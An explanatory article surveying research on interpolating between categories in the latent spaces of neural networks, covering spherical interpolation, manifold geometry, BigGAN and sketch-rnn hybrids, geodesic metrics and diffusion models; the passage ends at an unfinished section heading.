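# Points between concepts: what interpolating between categories shows about how neural networks organise meaning

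## What it means to take a point between two categories

Neural networks, the programs behind image generators and chatbots, turn each photograph, word or sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Researchers have averaged the vectors for a dog and a daisy, for two faces and for two days of the week, and then run the network on the result. This is called interpolation, which means taking points along a path from one vector to another. It helps researchers study how a network organises meaning because it puts the network in a state that its training data may never have produced. If the output between two categories is orderly, the network may represent them as parts of one continuous range. If the output is incoherent, there may be nothing between them, or the experimenter may have chosen a bad path.

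A "concept" here is a distinction that a person or a network draws consistently. Someone who sorts a cupboard into mugs and bowls, and sorts it the same way a week later, has both concepts, even if they can't define either. A network has the concept "mug" if something in its numbers reliably separates mugs, including ones that weren't in its training data, from other things. This definition leaves open whether the network understands mugs.

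### From an input to a vector and back

An exercise in the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) uses images of two galaxies, one compact and one elongated. An encoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector, converts each image into a code, and a decoder converts codes back into images. Suppose for simplicity that each code has only two numbers, and that the compact galaxy's code is (1, 3) and the elongated one's is (5, 1). The point halfway between them is (3, 2). That code didn't come from an observed galaxy, but the decoder can still produce an image from it because it accepts any pair of numbers. The exercise decodes six points on the line between the two galaxies' codes, and neighbouring points give similar galaxies.

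The latent space is the space of vectors that a network uses to represent its inputs or generate outputs. An embedding is the vector that stands for one item, such as a word, an image or a film.

Many image generators have no encoder. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) describes a generator that turns 100 random numbers into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels and was trained on about three million photographs of bedrooms. It is part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, and training adjusts the generator to make that harder. Any list of 100 numbers in the right range is a valid input, so a researcher can pick two random lists that each produce a bedroom and feed in the points between them.

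Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token and passes these embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors, called activations, from the ones it receives. The model uses the last activations to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. A researcher can replace the activation at one layer with a different vector and let the remaining layers run. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) use this operation in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* for steering, which means replacing or shifting an activation to see how behaviour changes. Replacing an activation lets a researcher place a midpoint deep inside a model, where perhaps no prompt would ever have put it.

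### The straight line and the arc

Write a and b for the two vectors and α for the fraction of the path covered, so that α = 0 gives a, α = 1 gives b and α = 0.5 is the midpoint. Linear interpolation follows the straight line between them:

z(α) = (1 − α) a + α b

Spherical interpolation, often shortened to slerp, follows an arc:

z(α) = (sin((1 − α)θ) / sin θ) a + (sin(αθ) / sin θ) b

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors. If a and b have the same length, every point on the arc has that length too.

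In spaces with many dimensions, the choice determines whether the generator receives the kind of input it received in training. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) uses a latent space of 512 dimensions for the face generator StyleGAN. In a typical generator, each number in a training input comes independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. With 512 dimensions, the squared length of the vector is a sum of 512 squares that average 1 each, so the length is about √512, or 22.6, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. The training inputs therefore lie in a thin shell at radius 22.6, with practically nothing inside it. Although the bell curve is highest at zero, a vector is near the centre only if all 512 numbers are small at once, which almost never happens.

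Averaging two of these vectors halves the variance in each position, because positive and negative values partly cancel. The midpoint therefore has a length of about √256, or 16, which puts it 6.6 units inside the shell, or roughly nine standard deviations. Just a tenth of the way along the line, the length has already dropped to 20.5, three standard deviations below the typical length.

White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, made the same calculation for 100 dimensions, where the length falls from 10 to about 7, and proposed spherical interpolation as the remedy. He took the formula from computer animation, where it is used to rotate objects evenly. Two independent vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles, and for θ = 90° the midpoint of the arc is 0.71 (a + b), against 0.5 (a + b) on the line. Both midpoints point in the same direction, but the one on the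 arc is 1.41 times as long, which puts it back in the shell. White compared rows of pictures with identical ends and found a weak stretch in the middle when he interpolated linearly, but none when he followed the arc. An experimenter who had seen only the linear rows might have wrongly concluded that the network had nothing between its categories, because the vectors in the middle were too short.

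Later work showed that following the arc only partly solves the problem. Agustsson, Timofte and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal transport maps for distribution preserving operations on latent spaces*, showed that a mismatch is inevitable on the straight line, because the variance of each coordinate is multiplied by 1 + 2α(α − 1), which is less than 1 everywhere except at the two ends. They also found that the arc gives the right average length but leaves a smaller mismatch in the spread of lengths. Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, showed that a correct length is not enough. They gave two image generators a vector whose entries all had the same value, scaled to the most likely length, and neither produced a realistic picture.

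*Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models* changes the training distribution instead of the path. The new distribution puts much more of the probability near the centre, so straight lines pass through well-populated regions. According to the paper, the usual assumptions about the quality and meaning of in-between points may not hold unless the path and the distribution are matched.

A category is not a single vector, so a path between categories could start from one frog or from the average of many. Averaging many vectors makes the length problem worse. Landolsi and Kahl (2025), in *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models*, averaged the latent vectors of up to 96 photographs of tree frogs, found by running an image generator backwards from each photograph. Plain averages gave washed-out pictures with little detail. Restoring the average to full length fixed this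 for small groups but not for large ones. The vectors of real photographs share a slight bias, which survives averaging while the random parts cancel. Stretching the average back to full length then multiplies the bias by about the square root of the number of photographs, or roughly tenfold for 96.

### Why a straight line leaves a curved surface

A manifold is a curved surface or line inside a larger space, such as the surface of the Earth. A straight line from Lisbon to Tokyo runs through rock, and its midpoint, the exact average of the two positions, is deep underground. An aircraft flying between the two cities follows the curve of the globe instead. A straight line between any two points on a sphere leaves the surface in the same way, and the thin shell of Gaussian vectors is a sphere for practical purposes.

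Natural data are thought to have a similar but far less regular shape. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers, and almost all such lists look like static. Photographs occupy a thin part of that space, and most researchers assume that the vectors networks compute from natural inputs also lie on or near manifolds. A vector is in-distribution if it resembles the vectors that natural inputs produce, and off-distribution otherwise. A vector of the right length can still be off-distribution because, as White pointed out, a latent space often has more dimensions than are needed to represent the data, which leaves "dead zones" where no training examples fall.

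Karras and colleagues give one reason why learned spaces bend. If a set of portraits varies in masculinity and hair length but includes no long-haired men, every region of the latent space still has to produce a portrait, and none may produce the missing combination. The relation between vectors and features therefore warps until that combination takes up no room. A straight path then no longer corresponds to a steady change in any feature. They note that features absent from both ends may even appear in the middle.

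Unlike the surface for Gaussian inputs, the surface that activations lie on isn't chosen in advance, so researchers have to estimate it from examples. Wurgaft and colleagues fit a smooth surface through the activations for related items, such as the weekdays, which lie around a ring. They then compare the straight path with one that stays on the surface. *Why Steering Works* (2026) bases its account on the assumption that output quality declines steadily as steering pushes activations off the manifold. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) reports that a straight path through the latent space of StyleGAN2 produced images with ambiguous classes, unnatural warping and deformed textures, while a path between the same ends that followed a measure of perceptual distance produced coherent images. Two categories therefore have no single midpoint, because the result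 depends on the path and the space.

### Blend, uncertainty or artefact

The output at the midpoint between two categories can be interpreted in three ways. It may be a blend, with features of both categories. A spork, for example, has the bowl of a spoon and the tines of a fork, and people recognise it as a combination rather than wondering which of the two it is.

A point midway between two categories in a network can represent uncertainty about which category is meant, rather than a mixture of the two. Similarly, a forecast that gives a fifty per cent chance of rain expresses uncertainty about whether the day will be wet or dry, and does not predict half-wet weather.

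An artefact is a point that has no settled meaning in the network. The average of two telephone numbers looks like a telephone number, but usually nobody answers when it is dialled, and anyone who does has no connection with either of the original subscribers. Similarly, a tidy output at a midpoint can be an accident of the arithmetic.

Repeated runs help to distinguish a blend from uncertainty. If an image generator starts from the same midpoint with fresh random noise each time and draws a dog in half the runs and a daisy in the other half, the midpoint behaves as an uncertain choice between the two. If every picture has both fur and petals, it behaves as a blend. The check works less well on networks that give one fixed output. If such a network is trained to minimise squared error and two pictures are equally likely, its best output is their average, so uncertainty produces an image that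 looks like a blend.

### Occupancy, coherence, use and recognition

Four tests bear on the choice between these readings.

Occupancy is whether natural inputs ever land at the point. An experimenter can compare the midpoint's length with typical vector lengths, measure its distance to the nearest real examples, or run a statistical test. Bodin and colleagues ran a standard test on 200 photographs that they had converted into latent vectors. Many of the vectors failed the test even though they reproduced their photographs accurately, and interpolation was more likely to give poor pictures when it started from these vectors. A midpoint between a dog and a daisy will probably fail on occupancy because nothing in nature lies between the two. Its output may therefore reflect how the network responds to strange input more than how it ordinarily works, though failing on occupancy does not make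 the midpoint an artefact.

Coherence is whether the output is well formed. It depends on the endpoints as well as the path between them. *Projected Coupled Diffusion for Test-Time Constrained Joint Generation* (2025) found linear interpolation between photographs of faces reliable only when the two faces had a similar structure and position in the frame. A test of coherence also needs a standard for what counts as well formed, because a picture can be sharp and well drawn while showing something impossible. *From Pixels, Without Pre-training* (2026) reports that structures from both ends can blend on paths between classes as distant as a bottle and a dog, even though the pictures in between need not show plausible natural objects.

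The test of use examines how the network computes with the midpoint, rather than how the output looks. For example, while a language model is working out the age of someone three years older than Alice, an experimenter could replace the activation for Alice's age with the midpoint of the activations for 4 and 8. An answer of 9 would show that the later layers had treated the midpoint as 6 and added 3. Answers split between 7 and 11 would point to uncertainty about which age was meant, and an unrelated answer such as "Tuesday" would point to an artefact. Of the four tests, this one gives the most direct evidence about the network's own organisation, and it cannot be done by looking at a row of pictures.

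If twenty viewers give the same picture the same description, and give it again a month later, they recognise something in it. But the description has to be of something between the two categories, because if all twenty say "dog", they have only recognised one of them.

*Latent Variable Modeling for Generative Concept Representations and Deep Generative Models* (Chang, 2018) set a common standard for a good interpolation: every point should decode to a realistic item, and the items should change meaningfully from one end to the other. That standard covers coherence and part of recognition. A path could meet it even if the network doesn't use any of the points as in-between values.

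### What a smooth sequence can settle

Rows of gradually changing pictures are the most familiar product of interpolation, and researchers have long offered them as evidence of learning. Radford and colleagues argue that sharp transitions along a path suggest the generator has memorised its training pictures, while meaningful changes, such as objects appearing and disappearing, suggest it has learned relevant representations. In one of their rows, a windowless bedroom slowly acquires a giant window. *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs* (2017) argues that a generator that had memorised its data should produce output that stays close to one training example over a long stretch of the path and then switches to another. The curves generated in that study changed gradually.

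This is reasonable evidence against memorisation. It has almost no bearing on the choice between blend, uncertainty and artefact, because the usual neural generators are continuous functions, and a continuous function gives a continuous sequence whatever it has learned. Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, write a strong form of the property as an inequality:

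‖G(z′) − G(z)‖ ≤ L ‖z′ − z‖

G is the generator, z and z′ are two inputs, and L is a constant that depends on the network. Halving the step between inputs halves the largest possible change in the output, so any row of pictures looks smooth if the steps are small enough.

Even a network that has learned no concepts can gradually change one image into another. *generating large images from latent vectors* (2016) shows pictures from an untrained network with random weights, the adjustable numbers that training would normally set. *A Diamond is Forever* (2016) explains that such a network takes the position of each point in the picture together with a latent vector. Varying the vector produces a wide range of abstract patterns. If the functions inside the network are continuous, moving along a path between two vectors gradually changes one pattern into another.

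Continuity can also force a generator to draw things between categories. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) notes that a continuous function cannot map a connected space onto a disconnected one. A Gaussian latent space is connected, so if the real data fall into separate clusters, a generator that covers two of them must also produce something in the gap. A hybrid image may therefore exist only because the generator is continuous. Tanielian and colleagues trained a generator on two clusters of points on a plane. It divided its latent space into two halves, and inputs from the strip between the halves landed between the clusters. They also proved an upper limit on precision, roughly the share of outputs that fall on the real data, for a generator that covers both clusters equally. The limit drops as the clusters move apart and as the generator's Lipschitz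 constant L gets smaller.

Designers have some control over how much of the path between two categories the transition occupies. *Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder* (2026) presents a generator that switches quickly between types of object, and counts this as a strength because a reliable generator should rarely draw an impossible hybrid. By the reasoning of 2015, a sharp switch was a warning sign. Karras and colleagues divide a path into tiny segments and add up the perceptual differences between neighbouring pictures, which makes it possible to compare generators by how drastically their pictures change. This more exact measurement does not settle how to interpret the midpoint, because a steady change is compatible with every reading of it. A spoon can gradually grow tines, the probability of "dog" can gradually fall from 99 per cent to 1 per cent, and a picture of a dog can gradually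 fade into an all-green rectangle, which Bodin and colleagues mention as an example of what linear interpolation can produce, and then brighten into a daisy.

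## Drawings and photographs halfway between two classes

An early demonstration of interpolation between categories used line drawings. Ha and Eck (2017), in *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings*, trained a network called sketch-rnn on sketches from Quick, Draw!, an online game that gives players less than 20 seconds to draw a named object. The network represents a sketch as a list of pen movements rather than a grid of pixels. An encoder compresses the list into a latent vector of 128 numbers, and a decoder draws a new sketch from that vector, one pen movement at a time.

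Ha and Eck trained the network on cats and pigs together, encoded a cat's face and a whole pig, and decoded points along an arc between the two vectors. The coherence of the sketches in between depended on one number in the training objective:

Loss = L_R + w_KL L_KL

L_R measures how badly the decoder reproduces the original sketch, and L_KL measures how far the latent vectors depart from a standard Gaussian distribution. The weight w_KL sets the balance between them. When w_KL is low, the vectors for different sketches can lie far apart with unused space between them. A higher weight pulls the vectors closer together, which leaves fewer gaps for a path to cross. Networks with a higher weight drew more coherent sketches between the cat and the pig, but reproduced individual sketches less accurately.

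The path from a cat's face to a whole pig changes the species and adds a body. Ha and Eck were able to add a body without changing the species. They subtracted the vector for a pig's head from the vector for a whole pig and added the difference to the vector for a cat's head, and the decoder drew a whole cat. A sketch that looks intermediate on the path from cat to pig may therefore be halfway to having a body rather than halfway between the species.

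They also put four sketches (a whole pig, a rabbit's head, a crab and a face) at the corners of a grid and filled in the rest by interpolation. In parts of the region between the crab and the face, the decoder drew a rabbit's head, whose ears turned into the crab's claws. The sketch is well formed and easy to recognise, but it shows a third class from the training data rather than a blend of crab and face. The rabbit in one corner may have contributed, because points inside such a grid mix all four corner vectors.

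Ha and Eck then drew some hybrids by hand, including a rabbit with a pig's mouth and tail and a rabbit with crab claws, and tested how well networks trained on the four classes could reproduce them. With a weight of 1.00, the output was an ordinary member of one class, without the pig features or the claws. With a weight of 0.25, the odd features remained but the sketches were less coherent. So the kind of network that gave the cleanest path between cat and pig could not reproduce the hand-drawn hybrids. Ha and Eck judged these few examples by eye, but the results suggest caution about tidy sequences, because a network can produce one by turning every input into something familiar.

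The approach did not extend to many classes. A version of sketch-rnn trained on 75 classes at once drew incoherent sketches with features from several of them. Ha and Eck suggested supplying the class separately from the latent vector, and the best-known hybrid photographs come from models that do this.

### One vector for the class and one for everything else

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, a generative adversarial network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled categories. The generator takes a class vector, which is an embedding the network learns for each category, and a noise vector, which is a list of random numbers. The noise vector has 120 numbers for pictures 128 pixels wide and 160 for pictures 512 pixels wide.

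The generator splits the noise vector into pieces of 20 numbers, joins each piece to the class vector and passes the combined vector to one block of layers. A linear formula in the block converts the combined vector into gains, which multiply the block's activations, and biases, which are added to them. Because the formula is linear, a class vector halfway between "dog" and "daisy" gives every block the exact average of the two classes' gains and biases. The picture is not the average of a dog picture and a daisy picture, because the activations also pass through many non-linear steps.

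A post on the blog AI Weirdness shows pictures made by averaging the class vectors for "saluki dog" and "daisy", which it calls dogflowers. It also mixes a thimble with a zucchini, and recommends adding a thimble to make an object small or a church organ to make it ornate. The pictures are the author's favourites, so they don't show how often the average of two classes looks good. The post mentions the point between a bathtub and a butcher's shop only briefly.

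Brock and colleagues also moved between classes while holding the noise vector fixed. The pose often stayed the same throughout, but whether a picture was in greyscale depended on the noise and class vectors together. Sanderson, in *BigGAN interpolations*, animated such paths and noticed that quite different animals kept the same pose and that a cat's eyes became a dog's eyes in the same place. He took this as a sign that the network in some sense understands the scene. A more modest explanation is that training combines every class with the same kind of noise, so the generator can use one code for layout in all of them. Either way, the shared layout helps explain why a point between two animals can look like an animal. The eyes and limbs are already lined up, which is not true when two unrelated photographs are laid over each other.

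In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) did the reverse, moving the noise vector while holding the class fixed. They used a BigGAN trained on photographs of places and asked people to describe the main differences within pairs of generated pictures. The 5,120 descriptions covered cottages, kitchens, lakes and outdoor markets. People reported added snow, livelier streets, autumn leaves and changes of camera angle, so the noise vector controls much more than pose. Of the terms that came up more than once, 44 per cent appeared for only one of the four kinds of place. Some of what the noise vector controls is therefore probably specific to a class, and there is no obvious way to keep it fixed along a path between classes. Schwettmann and colleagues also note that equal steps in different directions may not look equally large,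 so the numerical midpoint of a path may not look like the middle.

### Midpoints that training never covered

BigGAN was trained with 1,000 class vectors, but never with the average of two. Hoang and Williams (2023), in *Generating airshower images for the VERITAS telescopes with conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, compared a midpoint between class vectors with a midpoint between noise vectors. VERITAS is a set of four telescopes in Arizona that record the faint flashes of light produced when gamma rays and other particles strike the atmosphere. Hoang and Williams trained a small generator on five classes of simulated camera image, with 20,000 images in each class. One class contained the rings left by muons, a type of particle, and the other four contained gamma-ray showers, with one class for each quarter of the camera's field of view.

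The class vector had five numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. The noise vector had 100 numbers. In the first experiment, Hoang and Williams held the noise fixed and moved in a straight line from the class vector for the first quarter, (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), to the one for the second, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The images near the middle were non-physical. In the second, they held the class fixed and moved between two random noise vectors, and the images changed smoothly and looked physically plausible.

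Hoang and Williams attribute the difference to what training had covered. The generator had received noise vectors from all over the noise space but class vectors only from the corners of the class space, so it had never received a class vector such as (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The test of occupancy, applied separately to the two inputs, predicted coherence correctly in this case. The evidence is thin, since they show only one example of each path and judge it by eye.

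A real shower can fall across the border between two quarters of the camera, so natural images between these two classes do exist, but the telescope generator did not produce one at the midpoint. Nothing in nature lies between a saluki and a daisy, yet BigGAN's pictures delighted the people who made them. In these two cases, whether something real existed between the categories did not predict whether the midpoint would be coherent. BigGAN may have done better because it learned its class vectors, and learned 1,000 of them, including many for closely related breeds of dog, while the telescope generator had five fixed labels with nothing in common. Neither study tested this explanation.

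The noise midpoints in the telescope experiment were not quite typical either, because they lay on a straight line and so were shorter than the vectors used in training. Short vectors can improve pictures. Brock and colleagues shortened BigGAN's noise vectors by redrawing any number above a chosen threshold. This made individual pictures better but less varied, because the output moved towards the most typical examples. Many of their models, though, produced saturated, damaged pictures from the shortened vectors. Only 16 per cent of models trained without a special penalty could use them without this damage, compared with 60 per cent of those trained with it. A short midpoint can therefore fall in a dead zone in one generator and produce an unusually typical picture in another.

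### Why a continuous generator has to cross the gap

Dogflowers appear only if someone supplies the average of two class vectors, but a generator without a class input can produce hybrids in ordinary use because it is continuous. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Khayatkhoei, Singh and Elgammal, 2018) shows this with a one-dimensional example. The latent input z is a single number drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, and the real data consist of two equally common values, −2 and +2. An ideal generator G would output −2 for every negative input and +2 for every positive one, but a continuous generator cannot make the sudden jump this requires at zero.

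Suppose the generator covers both classes, so that G(z₁) = −2 and G(z₂) = 2 for some inputs z₁ < z₂. Because G is continuous, by the intermediate value theorem it must output every number between −2 and 2 somewhere between z₁ and z₂, although none of these numbers occurs in the data. The generator can avoid this only by leaving out one of the classes, which GANs sometimes do.

The same reasoning shows how much of the latent space the gap takes up. Let w be the width of the gap, which is 4 here. Let s be the last point before z₂ at which G equals −2, and let t be the first point after s at which G equals 2. Every input strictly between s and t gives an output inside the gap. If the slope of the generator never exceeds L, its output can change by at most L(t − s) over this stretch, so

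w = G(t) − G(s) ≤ L (t − s), which gives t − s ≥ w / L

With L = 8, the stretch is at least 0.5 long, a quarter of the interval from −1 to 1, so at least a quarter of the outputs match neither class. With L = 40, the minimum is 5 per cent. A steeper generator produces fewer of these outputs, but Khayatkhoei and colleagues point out that the methods used to keep training stable also discourage steep functions.

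The limit on precision that Tanielian and colleagues proved is the counterpart for Gaussian inputs with any number of dimensions. Suppose the data form two equally common groups at a distance D from each other, and the generator draws equally from both. If a share P of its outputs falls on the real data, then

P + (D / (√(2π) L)) exp(−½ [Φ⁻¹(P/2)]²) ≤ 1

Here Φ⁻¹(P/2) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share P/2 of the probability below it. For D/L = 0.5, the precision is at most about 81 per cent, so at least about 19 per cent of the outputs are in neither group. The proof relies on the known fact that, of all the ways to divide a Gaussian distribution into two regions of given probability, a flat cut has the smallest boundary. A generator therefore does best by confining the in-between outputs to a thin, flat slab.

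More classes mean more borders, and Tanielian and colleagues show that the upper limit on precision falls towards zero as the number of classes grows. In a test with 25 widely separated clusters of points on a plane, precision came close to zero. They also used the generator's slope, which is how quickly its output changes as its input changes, to find the borders. A generator that puts few outputs between classes must cross those gaps steeply, so outputs from the steepest places are likely to lie between classes. When they sorted generated handwritten digits by steepness, the steepest included ambiguous shapes that resembled both a 0 and a 6. Among generated pictures of clothing, the steepest included shoes with unrealistic shapes. Discarding the steepest fifth of the digits raised precision from 91.2 to 93.3 per cent but lowered the share of real digits that the generator covered from 93.7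 to 91.8 per cent.

Supplying the class separately reduces the problem, because the generator no longer has to produce every class from one connected cloud of noise. Tanielian and colleagues found that the problem remains in BigGAN, since a class such as "bubble" appears in such varied settings that there can be gaps within the class itself.

The argument shows that the generator must output something in the gap, but not what. In one dimension, the only way from −2 to 2 is through 0, but there are countless routes from one class of image to another. The picture can turn into a blend, fade to grey, or pass through a third class, like the rabbit that appeared between the crab and the face. Choosing between these routes requires some way to compare them.

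### Measuring a path by how much the picture changes

Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, measure distance in latent space by how much the output changes. They worked with variational autoencoders, which, like sketch-rnn, have an encoder, a decoder and a training objective that keeps the latent vectors close to a Gaussian cloud. Let J be the Jacobian of the decoder, a table with a row for each pixel and a column for each latent number, which records how fast the pixel changes when that number changes. A small step Δz in latent space changes the picture by about J Δz, and the squared size of the change is

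‖J Δz‖² = Δzᵀ (JᵀJ) Δz

The matrix JᵀJ is the pull-back metric. It carries the ordinary distance between pictures back into the latent space. If the first latent number changes the picture ten times as fast as the second, with no overlap in the pixels they affect, then a step along the first counts as ten times as long. The length of a path γ is the sum of all its small steps, measured in this way:

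Length = ∫₀¹ ‖J γ′(t)‖ dt

A geodesic is the shortest path between two points by such a measure, like an aircraft's route from Lisbon to Tokyo. It usually looks curved when drawn in the latent space.

This measure alone does not keep a path close to the data. The decoder is unreliable in regions where it had no training examples, and if its output happens to change slowly there, the region becomes a short cut. Arvanitidis and colleagues therefore use the fact that the decoder gives two values for each pixel, an average μ and a standard deviation σ, which expresses uncertainty. The expected metric has a term for each:

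M = J_μᵀ J_μ + J_σᵀ J_σ

The second term is large wherever the uncertainty changes quickly. If uncertainty rises steeply at the edge of the data, this term adds a lot to the length of any path that leaves the data. Arvanitidis and colleagues compare the effect to a wall.

An ordinary decoder's uncertainty is arbitrary in regions without data, sometimes high and sometimes low. Many implementations fix it at a constant, which makes the second term zero. Arvanitidis and colleagues replaced this part of the decoder with a network whose uncertainty grows with distance from the centres of the data, so paths through poorly supported regions are long by design. This is sensible if the aim is to stay near real examples, but it means that the geodesic reflects the researchers' decision as well as what the decoder learned.

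In a test of the method on handwritten digits, the picture changed abruptly along the straight path between a 0 and a 1, and more gradually along the geodesic. Some of this improvement probably comes from the spacing of the points rather than the route. Points on a geodesic are evenly spaced according to the new measure, so more of them fall where the picture changes fast. A sequence sampled this way would look smoother even along the straight path.

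A second test avoids this difficulty because it does not involve looking at sequences. Arvanitidis and colleagues sorted unlabelled digits into groups by distance and compared the groups with the true labels. Replacing straight-line distance with geodesic distance raised the accuracy score from 78 to 94 per cent for the digits 0, 1 and 2, from 78 to 90 per cent for 3, 4 and 7, and from 65 to 81 per cent for 5, 6 and 9. Two points on opposite sides of a border can be close in the latent space even though the decoder places them far apart. Geodesic distance reflects that separation, which is good evidence that it captures something about how the network arranges the digits.

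How much the curvature matters depends on the data. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) reports that, for faces and photographs of house numbers, straight lines in the latent space were already fairly close to geodesics. It suggests that this may be why simple interpolation so often gives plausible pictures, but notes that it covered only one type of network and two collections of images. The difference between straight lines and geodesics is much easier to see in pixel space, where a straight line between two photographs is a cross-fade, with one image fading as the other appears. *Riemannian Metric Matching for Scalable Geometric Modeling of Distributions* (2026) learns a metric directly from the data and uses it to find paths between two handwritten versions of the same digit. The cross-fades contain faint traces of both versions, while on the learned paths one bends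 smoothly into the other.

### Sudden changes in diffusion models

Most of this work concerned networks with a small latent space, but many current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture remains. In *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025) used methods from physics to study one of these models, Stable Diffusion. They looked for borders in its latent space like those between physical phases. Liquid water, for example, changes little over a wide range of temperatures and then freezes into another phase, ice, at a particular one.

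They examined two-dimensional slices of that space and estimated the Fisher metric, which measures how easily pictures generated from neighbouring points can be told apart. To do this, they compared pictures with CLIP, a network that turns images into vectors, and fitted a function whose curvature gives the metric. They first checked the method on two physics models with known solutions. On the Ising model of magnetism, its error in estimating how energy changes with temperature was less than a quarter of the next best method's.

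They found distinct phases in Stable Diffusion. Geodesics within a phase were almost straight, which agrees with the earlier result for faces and house numbers. At the borders between phases, geodesics were no longer almost straight, the metric changed abruptly, and the bound L on how fast the output can change grew without limit. The borders also had a fractal structure, with finer divisions appearing at smaller scales.

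This weakens the argument from connectedness. A gap of width w takes up a stretch of latent space at least w/L long, and that minimum shrinks to zero if L grows without limit. A diffusion model may therefore closely approximate the ideal generator with a jump, leaving almost no latent space for pictures between two categories. A straight path then shows one category up to the border and another after it, and the midpoint shows whichever category is on its side. Where the borders are fractal, a tiny shift of the path may change the category at the midpoint. The result applies to two-dimensional slices, though, and a path that can leave the slice might cross more gradually.

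### Paths that follow the data

Yu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Density Geodesics in Image Diffusion Latent Space*, looked for better paths through Stable Diffusion by using probability as the measure of distance. The length of a path in their method is

Length = ∫₀¹ ‖γ′(t)‖ / p(γ(t)) dt

where p is the probability density. A step through a region where images are half as probable counts as twice as long, so the shortest path tends to pass through probable images. A diffusion model does not give p directly, but it does estimate the direction in which probability rises fastest, known as the score, and this is enough to find the path.

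The procedure adds noise to both photographs and joins them with an arc. An optimiser then moves points on the arc until the path is as short as possible, and the model removes the noise from each point to produce a picture. Yu and colleagues compared the final paths with the starting arcs, using 15 pictures between each pair of photographs. The table gives two of their measures, and lower is better for both. The first compares the generated pictures as a group with the input photographs, and the second measures how uneven the visible steps are.

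| Photographs | Mismatch, arc | Mismatch, shortest path | Unevenness, arc | Unevenness, shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and human faces | 24.7 | 33.9 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| MorphBench, a set of image pairs for morphing | 37.9 | 46.5 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| Pictures from the web | 112.8 | 134.7 | 0.053 | 0.026 |

The shortest paths had much steadier steps and a slightly higher score on a separate measure of image quality, but their pictures matched the photographs less well. Yu and colleagues caution that the score for this match is unreliable for such small sets. They also report that the method works poorly when the two photographs are very different, perhaps because the optimiser gets stuck near the original arc. This seriously limits its use for paths between distant categories, which are the most likely to need a detour.

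They also tested the method on changes where the correct intermediate images are known. They rendered 40 short films of a cube, sphere or cylinder in which one thing varied, such as the object's colour or the camera's position. Many of the films were close to geodesics, so for simple changes the shortest path often resembles what actually happens. This check isn't possible for a dog and a daisy, because there is no real transformation between them to compare against.

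Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, object to using probability in this way. The images to which a diffusion model assigns the highest probability are often smooth and short of detail, so a path that favours them can have cartoonish pictures in the middle. They instead return to the pull-back metric, with the score in place of the decoder. The score changes quickly when an image moves off the data manifold and slowly when it moves along it. Under the metric JᵀJ, where J is now the Jacobian of the score, steps off the manifold therefore count as longer than steps along it, so the shortest paths tend to follow the manifold. In their experiments with images and video frames, these paths gave more natural transitions than earlier methods.

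All of these paths are approximations. *Stylization as Geodesic Navigation on Diffusion Manifolds*, which uses a related metric, notes that the exact equation for a geodesic requires the derivatives of JᵀJ, which are not feasible to compute for a diffusion model's network. Saito and Matsubara instead place a series of points between the two images and adjust them until the score changes as little as possible from one to the next.

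What lies between two images therefore depends on the path. Saito and Matsubara illustrate this with a cloud of points in the shape of a letter C. A straight line between two points on the C crosses the empty space inside it, and an arc also leaves the C, so the middle of either path can fall where there is no data. The path that favours probability moves into the densest part of the C and follows it round, so its middle is a highly typical example. Their own path runs parallel to the C and stays about as far from the densest part as the two ends are, so its middle is about as unusual as the examples it connects.

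## Images that diffusion models produce between categories without being asked

In most of the experiments so far, a researcher chose two images and computed the points between them, but diffusion models also produce images between categories in ordinary use. Hands with six fingers may be an example. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) attributes such images to mode interpolation, which means producing samples in the empty space between two modes, or clusters of similar examples in the data. The explanation resembles the argument that a continuous GAN must cross the gaps in its data, but here the overly smooth function is the score, which guides a diffusion model from noise to a picture.

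### From noise to a picture

To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to each training image in many small stages, often 1,000. The image at stage t is

x_t = √a_t x₀ + √(1 − a_t) ε

Here x₀ is the original image, ε is Gaussian noise, and a_t falls from almost 1 at the first stage to almost 0 at the last, where x_t is almost pure noise. The network receives x_t and t and learns to predict ε.

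This prediction also gives the score, which is the gradient of log p_t(x) and points in the direction in which probability rises fastest. Here p_t is the distribution of images with the noise of stage t. The score equals the predicted noise divided by √(1 − a_t), with a minus sign because removing noise leads back towards probable images.

Generation starts from pure noise at the last stage. The network estimates the score, the program moves the picture a short way along it, and the network then estimates the score for the next, slightly less noisy stage. In the standard method, DDPM, the program also adds a little fresh noise at each step. A popular faster method, DDIM, adds no fresh noise, so the same starting noise always leads to the same picture.

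### Two clusters on a line

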